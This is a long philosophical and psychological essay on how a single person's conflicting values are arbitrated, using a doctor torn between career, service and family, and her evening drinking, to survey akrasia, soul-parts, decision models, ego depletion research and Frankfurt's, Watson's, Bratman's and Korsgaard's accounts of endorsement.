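# How one person's competing values are arbitrated, and who speaks for the person at a given moment

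## What it means for one person to have competing values

A person has competing values when the things they care about call for different actions and no available action serves them all. Plato argued from such cases that the soul has parts. Philosophers of action still ask how a person torn between motives comes to act, and when the motive that prevails speaks for the person. The standard models in economics and decision theory give each person a single ranking of the options, but someone with conflicting motives may not have one. Psychologists study what determines which motive prevails, and several schools of psychotherapy invite clients to describe their competing motives as "parts" of themselves.

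Ana is a doctor who can take a research post (R), run a distant rural clinic (C), or stay at home to care for her father (H). She values achievement, service and family, and she would rank the three options differently by each value.

| What Ana cares about | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | R | C | H |
| Service | C | H | R |
| Family | H | R | C |

Each ranking is reasonable. The research post could make her name, and a clinic would at least be something she had built. The clinic's patients have no other doctor, her father needs help too, and research may help nobody for years. At home she would be beside her father, from the research post she could visit him, and at the clinic she would be far away. Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so listing what Ana cares about does not show which to choose.

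She also has a smaller problem that recurs daily. Every morning she resolves not to drink, and every evening she changes her mind.

A *part* of Ana here means a set of her motives or values that favours particular outcomes. Her concern for achievement is one part and her concern for her family is another. The word does not imply a separate person inside her.

### Control, authority and the outsider's record

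A part has *control* when it determines what Ana does. It has *authority* when its verdict rightly counts as her own, whether or not it controls what she does. Suppose she signs the research contract on the afternoon a rival wins a prize. Achievement had control that afternoon. Whether it had authority is a further question, since Ana may regard that particular hunger as vanity and stand by her family instead. (Harry Frankfurt's well-known answer looks to a person's desires about their own desires.)

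An outsider, such as an economist modeling Ana's choices or a relative who must one day decide on her behalf, may also need to record her preference. The signed contract supports "R over H", but her considered view supports "H over R". A cautious observer might record all three rankings instead of choosing one. A hospital filling a vacancy needs only the signature, but a relative who has to guess what Ana would want needs to know much more, and the signature could mislead them.

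### Conflict at a time and conflict across time

Ana's two problems differ in their timing. In *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity, and Liberalism*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo calls a set of psychological states unified to the degree that they are coherent and support one another. For desires, this means that the person could satisfy them together. States are fragmented to the degree that they fall short of this. A person may have conflicting states at the same moment or at different times.

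The career choice is a conflict at a single time, since Ana can see the pull of all three options at once and weigh them together. The drinking is a conflict across time. She may be wholeheartedly against it in the morning and wholeheartedly for it in the evening, without ever feeling torn. Each attitude is unopposed while it lasts, and the evening one has the advantage that she holds it when alcohol is available.

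A conflict at one time can also spread across situations. Sebo describes someone who thinks at work that they should take a promotion and thinks at home that they should take a demotion to be with their family. Ana could easily do the same, leaning towards R in the laboratory and towards H at her father's table. Sebo distinguishes several problems that follow. In indecision, her judgment changes from place to place. In compulsion, her judgment holds steady but a powerful desire causes her behaviour anyway. In half-heartedness, she does what she decided but keeps wishing she had done something else, so she enjoys it less and puts less effort into it.

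### Weakness of will

Philosophers have traditionally used "weakness of will", or akrasia, to mean free and intentional action against one's own current judgment of what would be best. Nothing described so far is weakness of will in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, under which a person shows weakness of will in doing *b* when they do *b* intentionally, believe that an alternative *a* is open to them, and judge that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

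Ana's career choice does not meet the third condition, because she has not reached an overall judgment. Davidson's account of deliberation explains why her state is still coherent. He held that early in deliberation people make judgments of the form "in light of consideration *r*, *a* is better than *b*". Ana can judge that R is better than C in light of her career and that C is better than R in light of the patients. These judgments do not contradict each other, and neither commits her to a conclusion. Her three rankings are bundles of such judgments. Value conflict is therefore an ordinary stage of deliberation, and weakness of will can arise only after a person has reached an overall judgment to act against.

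Some philosophers have denied that a person can freely act against their own judgment about what they ought to do. R. M. Hare argued that such a judgment must guide conduct, and that it can do so only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?" The answer has to be a command to oneself, "Let me do *a*", and sincerely assenting to a command means obeying it if one can. Anyone who can do *a* but doesn't therefore never really judged that they ought to. If Hare is right, an outsider can much more easily tell what a person judges they ought to do, because their free actions reveal it. Apparent exceptions must then be cases of psychological inability or of lip service to other people's standards. J. L. Austin's counterexample is a dinner guest who calmly, and with no loss of control, takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert cut to provide one each. This kind of lapse seems common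 enough, and it fits neither of Hare's categories.

Davidson tried to explain how people can act against their better judgment while keeping a tie between judgment and motive. He accepted that people who judge *a* better than *b* want *a* more, and that people who want *a* more will do *a* if they intentionally do either. But he argued that "all things considered, *a* is better" is still a judgment relative to a body of reasons, just as a detective may say the evidence points to the colonel without yet concluding that he is guilty. The weak-willed person does not go on to conclude outright that *a* is better, and does *b*. Davidson considered this irrational but not contradictory.

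Michael Bratman's counterexample to Davidson's account is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. Sam says it would be best to abstain, and he seems to have fully reached that conclusion, but he keeps drinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers after Davidson think his account leaves out such cases. If they are right, a motive can control a person's action against their plain and final judgment.

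Ana is akratic, like Sam, on an evening when she pours a glass while thinking that she had better not. But she usually changes her mind first, and acting against this morning's judgment is not akrasia if this evening's judgment approves. Richard Holton would still call it weakness of will. On his account, weak-willed people too readily abandon a resolution, which is an intention formed to defeat inclinations they expect to feel later, as Ana's was that morning. Holton offered this as the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but Stroud and Svirsky (2025) note in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that he later became less sure. After looking at experiments on how people use the term, Holton and May suggested in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that the everyday notion is a cluster whose application depends on several factors. The narrower, traditional sense, akrasia, suits Ana's case better because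 it separates the evenings when she acts against her judgment from those when her judgment has changed.

The overruled judgment does not always have authority. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry and who discounts her growing misery in the programme. If Emily quits on impulse, she acts against her better judgment but may well be doing what she has most reason to do. Defenders of the traditional view answer that her reasoning is still defective, since she goes against her own conclusion. That can be true even if she has most reason to quit. In a comparison relevant to Ana's evenings, Alison McIntyre adds that a person who breaks a resolution while still seeing clearly the reasons for it is typically more rational than one who conveniently decides that those reasons no longer apply.

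### What a "part" can be

Plato's *Republic* divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes appetite as elemental desire for food, sex and other bodily pleasures, spirit as the part that seeks honour and admiration, and reason as the part that desires truth. Plato bases the division on the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while moving his hands is no exception, because one part of him is at rest while another moves. Someone who is thirsty but refuses to drink is both drawn towards the drink and held back from it, so Plato concludes that different parts of him must be responsible.

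Alasdair MacIntyre objected that the impossibility of both drinking and not drinking does not show that an undivided mind cannot *want* both. Barry and Nally, in *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, defend Plato by treating a desire as a disposition to act. Given the chance, and other things being equal, a man who wants to drink will drink, and a man who wants not to drink will refrain. If a soul without parts had both desires and the chance to satisfy either, it would both drink and not drink, which is a contradiction. One difficulty is that a stronger desire can block a weaker one, so that the man does only one or the other. Barry and Nally answer that in a soul without parts, other things *are* equal. They may mean that blocking requires one thing in the soul to act on another, in which case the soul has parts after all.

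The defence may succeed, but it shows only that two motives that can obstruct each other are distinct motives, not that they are two minds. Barry and Nally decline to defend that bolder claim. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, distinguishes two readings of Plato. On the strong reading, each part of the soul is itself a subject with beliefs and desires, much as a person is. On the weak reading, the parts are aspects of one person, distinguished by characteristic mental states that tend to conflict. Price finds that Plato's text does not settle the matter. He writes that the parts are certainly "agencies", but that it is more doubtful whether they are agents. *Agency in Plato's Republic* goes further, arguing that appetite can reason about means to ends and form a conception of its own good. On that view, Ana's wish to drink could itself plan the evening, whereas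 on the weak reading Ana does the planning, influenced by her wish.

Sebo offers three terms for differences that modern talk of "my work self" and "my family self" blurs. A *role* is a set of responsibilities, such as being a doctor or a daughter. A *persona* is the set of psychological states that someone presents in a situation, and a *personality* is the set of states that the person actually has there. If Ana acts brisk on the ward because her job requires it, she has a work persona. If she actually becomes less tender there, she has a work personality too. Sebo thinks that a persona tends to produce a matching personality over time, though the two can stay far apart, as with a spy who plays the loyal employee. Two roles can compete only for Ana's time, and only differences between her personalities put her values in conflict.

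In *You are both one self and many selves*, Luke Roelofs distinguishes two senses of "self". A self can be a persona, which emerges from mental processes and might be a stream of memories, a narrative or a set of commitments. (Sebo uses "persona" more narrowly.) A self can also be the *substrate*, whatever underlies mental life and makes it possible. One brain can sustain several personas, and these can conflict while their shared substrate remains unified. It is therefore not paradoxical to say that Ana is one person and also divided. The distinction does not determine how many personas she has, including whether her three values amount to three personas or to one persona with three concerns.

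### Whether asking for parts creates them

Therapists often ask clients to let a part "speak". Internal Family Systems is a therapy built on this practice, and *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* defines its parts as self-organizing patterns that appear in emotions, thoughts, sensations and motives. A sceptic will say that Ana has a single unorganized set of preferences, and that the request organizes them into parts. On this view, when someone asks to hear from "the ambitious one", she gathers the preferences that fit and speaks for them, and a different question would have produced different parts.

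*The multiple self and psychological openness* (Suszek, Kopera and Jakubczyk, 2025) reports five experiments with 989 participants in total. People prompted to think of themselves as multiple scored higher than people prompted to think of themselves as unitary on several measures of openness, including openness to change and the range of their values, by roughly a third to just under half of a standard deviation. The paper also suggests that many therapies teach clients to understand themselves as multiple. An interviewer who asks about a person's parts may therefore shift the values that person reports, which should concern anyone who hopes to record Ana's preferences by interview. The experiments do not show that the conflicting motives were absent beforehand, and Ana was torn about her father before anyone asked.

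*Personhood and the "multiple self" view* argues that David Velleman's distinctions between selves are ambiguous and arbitrary, and that the case for multiple selves is poorly motivated. Ana's "family" part could just as well be split into two parts, a duty to her father and a love of home.

These objections weaken some arguments about parts more than others. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a paper on the care of suicidal patients, says its thesis holds whether parts are literal subpersonalities or a convenient way to organize conflicting motives. Most explanations of control also hold either way, because they require only motives of differing strength. So do most accounts of authority, which add Ana's attitude towards those motives. Combining her rankings by votes or weights doesn't require inner voters either, but it does require a principled way to count her values, because splitting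 "family" in two would give it a second vote.

Bargaining requires more, because a party to a literal bargain can accept or refuse an offer and can keep or break its word. An aspect of a person can do neither. On the weak reading, a bargain between achievement and family is a model for finding a compromise that Ana herself must adopt. Sebo, who argues that people should tolerate inner conflict within limits, holds that a person's personalities have duties to one another. His view is easier to defend because these personalities take turns, so the one who decides on the ward is Ana in the frame of mind she has there. Bargains across time have the same advantage. Ana when she resolves in the morning not to drink, and Ana when she opens the bottle that evening, can each reason, plan and act without a therapist's question to prompt her.

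## What decides which value is in control at a given moment

Ana's wish to drink can control what she does one evening but not the next, even though the wine and its effects are the same. Psychologists and neuroscientists try to explain such shifts by dividing a choice into stages and asking what can alter each one.

### From noticing an option to acting on it

*The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* summarises Frost and McNaughton's five-stage model of choices between earlier and later rewards. The person perceives the options, recalls what each would bring, forms a value for each, compares the values, and makes one response while suppressing the others. In this literature, "value" means how attractive an option is to the person at the moment of choice, a narrower sense than in "Ana values her family". Researchers usually infer this attractiveness from what the person chooses.

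Suppose Ana is looking at an open bottle at nine in the evening. In a simple version of the valuation stage, she scores the drink on each feature she attends to, multiplies each score by the weight that feature has for her just then, and adds the results:

value of drinking = (weight of relief × relief) + (weight of tomorrow × effect on tomorrow)

Suppose drinking the wine scores +2 for relief and −2 for its effect on tomorrow, while not drinking scores 0 on both. If she gives tomorrow a weight of 2 and relief a weight of 1 in the morning, drinking is worth −2 to her and she resolves to abstain. If the weights are reversed in the evening, drinking is worth +2. Her beliefs about the wine's effects on her do not change. Attention also matters, because a feature she does not think of effectively has a weight of zero.

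Researchers often model the comparison stage as a gradual accumulation. The person starts neutral and drifts towards the more valuable option at an average speed *v* that grows with the difference in value, while random noise of size *σ* pushes them back and forth. They act when they reach a threshold at distance *a* from the starting point in either direction. The chance that the more valuable option wins is then 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*/*σ*²)), which is one half when the values are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. So when two motives are nearly matched, chance can determine which controls the action, and Ana may act differently on two very similar evenings.

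People's movements reveal some of this comparison. In *Decisions in Motion*, O'Hora, Carey and colleagues (2016) had over 600 visitors to a Dublin exhibition use a computer mouse to choose between sums of money at various delays. The visitors' hand movements reflected how they valued the delayed sums, and they chose the smaller, earlier sum more quickly as the larger one became less appealing. People also seem to differ in how they compare options. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* distinguishes comparing whole options from comparing them one attribute at a time. Someone who goes attribute by attribute may never form an overall score for an option. In that case, the weighted sum above predicts their choice but doesn't describe how they made it.

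Circumstances can affect any of these stages. Wording affects what a person thinks of first. People tend to be more patient when an experimenter tells them the date of a later payment rather than the number of days until it, which is called the "date/delay effect". The default option can matter too. People offered money today, with the option of waiting for more, usually consider today's money first and in more detail. People offered money later, with the option of taking less now, think of the future first, and that may make them more patient. The brain-stimulation experiment in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* also suggests that people wait more readily when they focus on their own future outcomes.

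Mood and company probably influence which value is in control partly by directing attention. A rival's prize makes Ana think about achievement, and sitting at her father's table reminds her of what he needs. The best-known experiments, though, manipulated bodily states, which seem mainly to change how much weight each value gets.

### Choosing for a hungrier or calmer self

The economist George Loewenstein studied how hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue change what people want. He argued that people rely too heavily on their present state when they predict what they will want in a different one. He and his colleagues called this an "empathy gap" within one person, because imagining yourself in another state is hard in much the same way as imagining someone else's feelings.

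*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes several earlier experiments. In one, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general-knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after the questions had made them curious. In another, male undergraduates underestimated how much sexual arousal would affect their behaviour. In a third, people failed to predict how much more they would value an object simply because they owned it.

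These experiments compared calm people with aroused people, and everyone was choosing for an aroused future. They show that calm people misjudge such a future, but not whether they allow for it at all. To find out, Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered a week later at a stated time of day. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas. The unhealthy ones were two chocolate bars, crisps and a nut snack. The experimenters approached some people just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, and they varied the delivery time in the same way. A week later they returned and asked each person what they wanted right now, without mentioning the earlier choice.

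| State when choosing ahead | State at delivery | Chose unhealthy a week ahead (of 50) | Chose unhealthy at once (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 39 | 46 |
| Full | Hungry | 27 | 44 |
| Hungry | Full | 22 | 41 |
| Full | Full | 13 | 35 |

(The last column is a calculation from the rounded percentages of people who switched.)

People who would be hungry at delivery ordered more unhealthy snacks, so they made some allowance for their future state. But so did people who were hungry when they ordered, whether or not they would be hungry at delivery. Among those who would be full at delivery, 22 of the hungry ordered something unhealthy, against 13 of those who had just eaten. Their hunger that afternoon influenced the order even though it had no bearing on how hungry they would be after lunch a week later. Read and van Leeuwen found the error about equally large whether people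 were going from full to hungry or from hungry to full.

A larger change appeared when the snacks arrived. A week ahead, 101 of the 200 people had chosen an unhealthy snack, and about 166 did so on the day. About 70 of the 99 who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. The empathy gap can't explain this. People in the top and bottom rows of the table were in the same state both times, so they could predict their later desire from their present one, yet they still chose more unhealthy snacks when the snack was immediately available. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, who know how strong the craving is and demand restraint only of their future selves. A common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards.

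The experiment has some limits. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it. Many participants also felt they ought to take the snack they had originally chosen, but the experimenters told them they could have anything, which removed a social pressure that might have kept them to their plans. In ordinary life, a colleague who remembered the order might add to that pressure, so the results may overstate how often people abandon such plans.

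### Whether two brain systems compete

If immediacy can shift control from one motive to another, each motive might depend on its own system in the brain. Samuel McClure and his colleagues proposed this in 2004, based on an experiment with 14 people. Participants chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones while a scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates from the same day to six weeks away. Several areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, responded more strongly when one option was money that day. Areas at the sides of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes responded to every choice, regardless of delay. When money was available that day and people chose to wait for the larger sum, this second set of areas was more active than the first. The researchers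 concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the work to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this interpretation in 2007. Their participants chose between a fixed sum now and a later sum whose size and delay varied. The experimenters used these choices to estimate how much each participant valued each delayed sum. Activity in the areas supposedly behind impatient choices rose and fell with that estimate. If those areas responded mainly to immediate rewards, their activity should not have tracked the value of later money so well.

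Kable and Glimcher's result suggests a simpler reading of the 2004 experiment. Money today may have produced more activity because participants valued it more, not because a special system responds to immediacy. McClure's group had tried to rule this out by adjusting for value, but they assumed that rewards lost value at a constant 7.5% a week. If participants gave extra weight to money available that day, the adjustment would not have removed all of the difference in value. Kable and Glimcher later found that the same areas track the value of both immediate and delayed rewards, in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (2010). They describe a small number of valuation areas as a "final common pathway" to choice.

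### Dieters who overrule taste

The dispute did not settle how anyone resists temptation if a single signal guides choice. To investigate this, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned the brains of 37 people who said they were dieting. Each person rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. The experimenters then picked a food that the person had rated neutral on both, and asked them to choose between it and each of the others. One choice, drawn at random, determined what the person got to eat.

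The experimenters classed 19 participants, based on their choices, as self-controllers, who considered both health and taste and turned down most foods they liked but thought unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how strongly people preferred each food to the neutral one. This activity reflected both health and taste in the self-controllers, but only taste in the other group.

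The experimenters had sorted people by whether health affected their choices, so any area that tracks the value behind a choice should reflect health in one group and not in the other. The difference between the groups therefore supports the idea of a shared value signal, but it does not explain why health counted for some dieters and not for others.

Hare and his colleagues looked for that explanation in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. In both groups, it was more active when people exercised self-control than when they failed to. Its activity did not track the health ratings, so the DLPFC did not seem to hold a competing value. The researchers concluded that it adjusts the vmPFC signal so that health counts, probably through another frontal area, since they found no direct link between the two. They agreed with Kable and Glimcher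 that one value signal guides choice, and with McClure's group that the DLPFC is important to self-control. But the evidence that the DLPFC adjusts the signal is correlational, and scans alone can't show that DLPFC activity caused anyone to refuse a food.

Later work mostly fits the single-signal view. The study of comparison strategies found that the striatum encodes differences in value between options after allowing for delay, in line with several earlier experiments. The brain-stimulation study looked for the value of delayed rewards in the striatum and the vmPFC because previous research had found it there. Many separate influences can still feed into a shared signal, so Ana's concern for tomorrow and her wish for relief can remain distinct motives even if her brain combines them before she acts. But the evidence now gives little support to dividing the brain into a patient system and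 an impatient one, and even if it did, identifying the real Ana with the patient system would be doubtful.

### Whether willpower runs out

People often blame a broken resolution on a hard day. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues developed this idea into a theory. They proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it for one task leaves less for the next, a condition they called *ego depletion*. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual test. One group starts with a task that demands self-control, such as naming the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in blue, while the other group does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

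Early results looked strong. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their meta-analysis of published studies found an effect of *d* = 0.62, where *d* is the difference between group averages in standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of that size means a randomly chosen "depleted" participant would do worse than a randomly chosen control about 67 times in 100. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and when Carter and McCullough reanalysed the data to correct for this bias, the effect fell close to zero. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes another meta-analysis that included unpublished work and found a reliable effect only on standardized tests.

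Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, in which 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people under a plan fixed in advance. The effect was not distinguishable from zero, as Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) note in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, questioned whether the first task had depleted anyone. In Baumeister's original version, participants formed a habit of crossing out every letter *e* in a text, then had to override it under more complicated rules. The replication used complicated rules without forming the habit first, so participants had less to resist.

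This was a fair objection, and a second large project used different procedures. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two depleting procedures. The planned analysis gave a statistically nonsignificant effect of *d* = 0.06. Even if that small effect is real, a depleted participant would do worse than a control only about 52 times in 100. The data were four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the researchers' alternative hypothesis of an effect around 0.30.

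The result was less clear when Vohs and colleagues included the participants whom their plan had excluded. The effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and the data were about equally likely under the two hypotheses. The effect also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue, but this analysis was exploratory, and fatigue may differ between people for reasons unrelated to the task. Englert and Bertrams argue that the project is inconclusive, which seems too favorable to the original theory. A small effect, or one confined to certain conditions, remains possible, but two large projects and the corrected meta-analysis give little reason to expect the medium-sized effect that made the theory famous. A long shift at the hospital may still affect Ana's evenings. These experiments tested whether one laboratory task impairs another, and exhaustion could affect her by making relief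 more attractive, without depleting any reserve of willpower.

### Control without authority

The snack experiment gives good evidence that control can shift with a person's state and with how soon a reward is available. It can't show which choice had authority, because the counts would be the same whether the 70 or so people who gave up their fruit betrayed their better judgment or found out what they really wanted.

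Hare and his colleagues took their standard for "failed" self-control from their participants' statements that they were dieting, not from the scans. A dieter who had privately decided the diet was pointless and happily chose the cake would have looked like a failure in the data.

An observer can't simply side with the calmer state either. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. At breakfast Ana may be just as wrong about what her evenings are like, and in the evening she may be wrong about the next morning. An experiment could measure how accurately she predicts her later pain, hunger or regret when she is in each state. But if all her predictions were correct and she still wanted the drink at night and not in the morning, better measurements would not show which wish was hers.

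## What makes a value the person's own

Philosophers have proposed several tests for when a motive has authority. Many of these tests depend on *endorsement*, the attitude by which a person stands behind a desire or value instead of merely having it. Philosophers disagree about what that attitude is.

On a reluctant evening, Ana drinks against her own judgment, and on a contented one she has changed her mind by nine o'clock and drinks without misgivings. By most of the tests, her wish to drink lacks authority on a reluctant evening. The tests give different results for contented evenings, when the wish conflicts only with what she thought that morning.

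### Wanting a desire to move you

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as have a drink, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt was mainly interested in *second-order volitions*, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. To show how these differ from other second-order desires, he described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take any.

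Frankfurt then compared three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three take the drug, but only the unwilling addict can sensibly complain that a force other than his own made him do it.

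On this account, a desire has authority if the person wants it to move them to act. On a reluctant evening, Ana resembles the unwilling addict, although she may be able to resist her desire. On a contented evening, she wants the wine and is happy to act on that desire, so the drinking is her own. But at breakfast she wanted her desire to abstain to prevail, so that desire was her own too. Frankfurt's test identifies which desire is her own at each moment, but it gives no reason to prefer one moment to the other.

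It may not even give an answer for each moment. Watson (1975) pointed out in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is just another desire. If Ana's desire to abstain needs backing before it can speak for her, her desire to act on that desire seems to need backing too, and so on without end. She could also be a wanton about her second-order volitions and not care which of them wins. Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and argued that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary, because refusing to go on asking doesn't explain why the last desire in the series has any special standing.

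Frankfurt later compared identification to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures several times eventually decides to accept the answer. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, this person doesn't have to believe that further checking would never turn up an error, only decide that no more checking is warranted. This makes stopping look reasonable instead of arbitrary, but a person can't settle whether a question remains open just by deciding. If Ana decides at nine o'clock that she has thought about the wine enough, she may be wrong.

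In the 1990s Frankfurt put more weight on *wholeheartedness*. A wholehearted person may still have conflicting desires, but is fully on one side of the conflict and satisfied to be there. Satisfaction, in his sense, means having no active interest in changing one's condition. This ends the regress because satisfaction is a state of the person's whole set of desires, not another desire that needs backing. But people can also lack interest in change because they are exhausted or sedated. Frankfurt answered that the lack of interest must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of their own condition. That excludes the sedated person, but it relies on evaluation, which the hierarchy of desires was supposed to explain. Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, argues that Frankfurt's writings contain several incompatible conceptions of freedom, and that this weakens his replies to the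 regress.

*Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt's 2004 lectures (Frankfurt, 2005), makes identification easier still. Frankfurt holds that people normally identify with their desires by default. Desires they accept, whether gladly or in "weary resignation", become theirs, however they came to have them. A desire they reject is outlawed. It may still overpower them, but it does so without legitimate authority and gives them no reason at all to act. Frankfurt imagines a sudden impulse to kill his beloved son, and denies that it gives him even a weak reason for his love to outweigh.

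On this later view, Ana's contented drinking is hers unless she rejects the wish to drink, and even tired resignation counts as accepting that wish. This standard seems too weak, because someone who has given up fighting a habit may accept it in this sense and still think it is ruining their life.

### What the person thinks worth wanting

Watson's alternative was to look at what a person values. He distinguishes a person's *motivational system*, everything that moves them to act, from their *valuational system*, the considerations behind their overall judgments about what to do. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. The two systems overlap, because valuing something involves wanting it to some degree. But a person can also be moved to act against their own judgment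 about what to do, and in that conflict their values have authority.

The systems can diverge in two ways. A person may desire something they don't value at all, like Watson's squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Or they may value what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. Ana's wish to drink could be either kind. If she thinks the relief is worth something but tomorrow's work is worth more, she gives up something she values by abstaining. If she thinks an evening drink has no value for her, the only drawback of abstaining is the discomfort of the craving, which is a reason to get rid of the craving by whatever means is best.

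Watson's account can also explain some of the evenings when Ana is content to drink. He notes that a desire, or the influence of alcohol, may briefly change what a person seems to value. While it lasts, they say the thing is worth having, but before and afterwards they judge that it isn't worth having even when they want it. This would describe Ana if she regrets her evening judgments every morning. But it doesn't describe every appetite, because people often value an activity only when they have an appetite for it, as most people value eating when they are hungry. If Ana thinks at breakfast that wine is good on evenings when she feels like it, her drinking expresses her values, and her morning resolution looks more like anxiety about her health or reputation.

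Watson also allows that a respectable motive may not reflect what the person values. A woman may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from her family only because of her upbringing, even though she judges that she has no duty to stay. Her reluctance is then as independent of her values as a craving would be. So Ana's pull towards her father could reflect her values or only her upbringing, and we can't tell which from the fact that it feels moral.

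Watson argues that a person can reject one of their values only from the standpoint of their other values. If they stepped back from all of them at once, they would have no point of view from which to judge anything. This is his answer to the objection that values may face the same regress as second-order volitions, since a person can reject a value as well as a desire. It explains why a person's values as a whole have a special standing to speak for them, but not which values have that standing when they conflict. Watson accepts that some conflicts may be impossible to resolve.

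A more damaging objection is that people sometimes stand fully behind an action that they don't judge to be best. Ana might think the clinic is the best choice, yet take the research post without feeling estranged from her decision. Watson later conceded that such cases are possible and that his original account was too rationalistic. His appeal to cool moments seems right as a protection against intoxication and panic, but calm people can also misjudge what they will want later, as the snack experiment showed.

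### Policies about what counts as a reason

Michael Bratman starts from the fact that a person's values often leave a choice open. Ana can value achievement, service and family, and judge that there is no best way to rank them. She may still adopt a policy of giving her father's needs extra weight for as long as he lives. Bratman calls this kind of commitment a *self-governing policy*, a policy about which desires or considerations to treat as reasons when deliberating, and how much weight to give them.

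Bratman thinks these policies can speak for a person because, like plans, they tend to persist and connect what the person intends today with what they do next month. Many philosophers in the tradition of John Locke think such psychological connections make someone the same person over time. If so, a self-governing policy contributes to a person's identity over time in a way that a passing second-order desire doesn't. Bratman adds that the policy must not seriously conflict with the person's other self-governing policies.

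Suppose Ana has a policy of not treating her wish for relief as a reason to drink on work nights. She can feel the wish as strongly as ever and still give it no weight in planning her evening. If she drinks reluctantly, she breaches the policy, and the wish controls what she does without having the authority to speak for her. If she drinks contentedly, the policy still speaks for her as long as it is in force and she has merely lost sight of it, but not if she has reconsidered and dropped it. If she adopts the policy every morning and abandons it every evening, it never organizes her life. Bratman's account then seems to imply that she has no settled standpoint about drinking, which may be correct.

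Elijah Millgram objects that circumstances can change so radically that a person's policies no longer apply. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany who has always followed his supervisor's advice not to base life decisions on rumours or let politics affect his career. Once the Nazis come to power, both policies are disastrous. Millgram concludes that human beings are divided into stretches of life, each suited to its own environment, and that no policy governs the transition from one to the next. Bratman replies that people can have more general policies for responding to the unexpected.

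*One Self per Customer?* applies a similar doubt to ordinary life. It describes a person as made up of "narrative threads", such as a lecturer's working life and home life, each with its own history, values and emotional tone. Some policies help to coordinate several threads, but no single story has to unite them all, and the policies need not add up to the full unity that Bratman expects. On this view, Ana's policies at the hospital may be entirely her own without determining anything about her evenings.

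### The person as a constitution

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman each look for some element of a person's psychology that can speak for the whole. Christine Korsgaard argues that no single element can do this. Following Plato's comparison of the soul to a city, she contrasts two pictures of inner conflict. In the "combat" picture, reason and passion fight, and the stronger one determines what the person does. It is then unclear why the result should count as the person's action and not just as the victory of a force inside them. In the "constitution" picture, the person is like a city whose laws set out how its citizens make decisions together. A decision belongs to the city if it is made by that procedure, whichever citizens proposed it. In the soul, appetite proposes an action, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision.

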